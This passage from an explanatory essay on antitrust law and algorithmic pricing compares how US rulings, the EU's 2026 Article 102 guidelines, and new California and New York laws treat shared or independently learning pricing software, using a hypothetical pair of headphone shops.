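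These early rulings also affect what evidence emerges. Plaintiffs usually get access to a defendant's documents and code only after their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. The Third Circuit objected that the lower court had in effect expected the guests to explain how secret software worked before they could see it. A dismissal at this stage is therefore almost no evidence that a program is harmless. Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) notes that several district courts had already dismissed claims about pricing software. In most of those cases the plaintiffs never got to examine the documents or code, so the dismissals don't count as failed attempts to find collusion.

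### European law on shared software and dominance

In Europe, a firm can take part in unlawful coordination through a shared computer system without contacting a competitor. The leading case concerned E-Turas, a Lithuanian travel booking system that capped the discounts travel agencies could offer. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that agencies that knew about the cap could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination. An agency could rebut this presumption by publicly distancing itself from the cap, reporting it, or regularly giving discounts above it. In guidelines from 2023, the European Commission added that competitors may be exchanging information unlawfully if they use the same pricing tool and it draws on their sensitive data.

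All of this requires some contact, even if it is indirect. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted in September, deal with a different part of EU law, the ban on abusing a dominant position. The Commission confirms that two or more firms can hold such a position together through tacit coordination alone, and writes that the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of this kind.

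The Commission looks at four factors when it assesses this kind of dominance. Suppose the two headphone shops are the only ones in their market, and their separate programs have both reached a price of €16.

1. **The firms can arrive at a common understanding of how to coordinate.** This is easiest with a few similar firms in a stable market, as here. The Commission adds that algorithms from platforms or other suppliers may help firms that are less alike.
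2. **Each can see whether the other is keeping to it.** The shops' prices are public, and the Commission notes that AI can make less transparent markets easier to watch.
3. **Something deters them from departing from it.** The Commission does not have to prove a threat or an actual punishment. The prospect of returning to €14 may be enough.
4. **Outsiders can't upset it.** There must be no new competitor or powerful customer able to force the price down.

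The shops could satisfy all four factors without any agreement or shared supplier. The guidelines are therefore unusual among official documents in describing how the law could reach independent learning programs. The third factor would be the hardest to establish, given Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's evidence that Q-learning programs often fail to deter undercutting.

Even if the shops were dominant, the Commission would also have to show an abuse, because dominance itself is legal. These guidelines cover conduct that shuts out competitors. If a third shop opened and both programs cut their prices to €13, that might look like an attempt to drive it out, but the shops' cost is €10 and EU law generally treats only prices below cost as predatory. The Commission says its approach to dominance also applies to excessive prices, which are a separate kind of abuse. But €16 is only 14% above the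 competitive price, and a court might well hesitate to call that excessive.

The European Commission says that abuse is an objective concept, so it generally doesn't have to prove that a firm meant to harm competition. This would help an investigator, because a firm could not defend itself just by saying that its managers didn't know what the program was doing.

The Commission cites no case or study for its statements about algorithms, and it admits that authorities have rarely enforced the law against firms that are dominant through tacit coordination. It would need much more evidence to win a case than it needed to publish a warning, including proof of the four factors in a real market. According to the law firm White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026), the guidelines took effect 30 days after their publication on 9 September.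 They bind only the Commission, as the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* (2026) points out, though national courts and authorities may follow them.

### New laws in California and New York

California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025, before any court had ruled on whether RealPage's software broke cartel law.

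California's law, Assembly Bill 325, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, including public data, to recommend or influence a price. Using or distributing such an algorithm is illegal if it forms part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another person into adopting the recommended price. Two shops that each build their own learning program are outside the definition. If they bought copies of the same program, the definition would cover it, but using it would still be illegal only if there were a conspiracy or coercion.

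The law also makes it easier to bring a case. A plaintiff under California's cartel law must now allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but not facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. This change may matter more than the new prohibitions, because more plaintiffs will get to see how the software works.

New York's law covers only rented homes but goes further there. It applies to software that collects information such as rents or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the basis of those recommendations breaks the law, whether or not the information is public. Tenants don't have to show that the landlords spoke to each other. The law therefore removes the main difficulty in the hotel cases, but only where one piece of software collects data from several landlords. It would not cover two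 landlords who ran separate programs that learned to keep rents high.

New York's law restricts algorithmic rent recommendations whether they raise or lower rents. This is a drawback because pooled data may help landlords lower rents sooner in a recession. The settlement with RealPage partly avoids this problem by letting the company's software keep learning from older data.

### Prudence or a gap in the law

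The law's answer depends on how prices became high, even when customers pay the same amount. The table applies it to the headphone shops.

| How both shops come to charge €16 | US cartel law | EU competition law |
|---|---|---|
| They agree on the price and program it in | Illegal | Illegal |
| A common supplier pools their private data, and both knowingly follow its advice | A claim of agreement may go ahead | May be an unlawful exchange of information |
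| They separately license the same program, which doesn't pool private data | The licences alone are not enough | Not necessarily illegal |
| Their separate programs learn to punish undercutting | Generally legal | Legal unless the shops are dominant together and abuse that position |
| Their separate programs misjudge demand | Generally legal | Generally legal |

Authorities and legislatures have thus acted mainly on the first two rows. One reading is that this is prudent, because the field evidence that programs coordinate prices is strongest where rivals share a supplier, as with American rents and Australian batteries. The remedy is also clear, because a court can order a supplier to stop pooling data without telling anyone what to charge. Breyer's objection to remedies for tacit collusion therefore has little force here. The Third Circuit drew a similar distinction. A research group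 had asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same Excel formulas, and the judges answered that the hotel guests had alleged much more.

Other lawyers see a gap in the law but disagree about where it is. *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025) concerns the third row. The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its treatment of shared software. The institute's lawyer in the Atlantic City case argued that the lower court's dismissal had created "a dangerously simple roadmap" for price fixing, according to the law firm Berger Montague (2025). The Third Circuit has since closed part of that gap. Canada's former competition commissioner was referring to the fourth row when he described collusion driven by AI as a gap in the law. No American ruling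 or statute described here would close it.

Acting only on shared data could also lead firms to replace one problem with another. A landlord who gives up pooled data may switch to a program that learns only from its user's own records and misjudges demand, as in Baek and colleagues' simulations. The settlements still allow programs to use public rents, which might prevent this mistake, but nobody is known to be checking whether it happens.

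Prudence is a good explanation for why courts and legislatures have not banned learning programs, but a poor one for why authorities have not examined them. A sector inquiry involves no finding that a firm broke the law, and in Germany and Britain it can lead to remedies without proof of an agreement. Either country's authority could choose a market where a few firms use learning programs, obtain copies, and test how each program responds when a rival program cuts its price.
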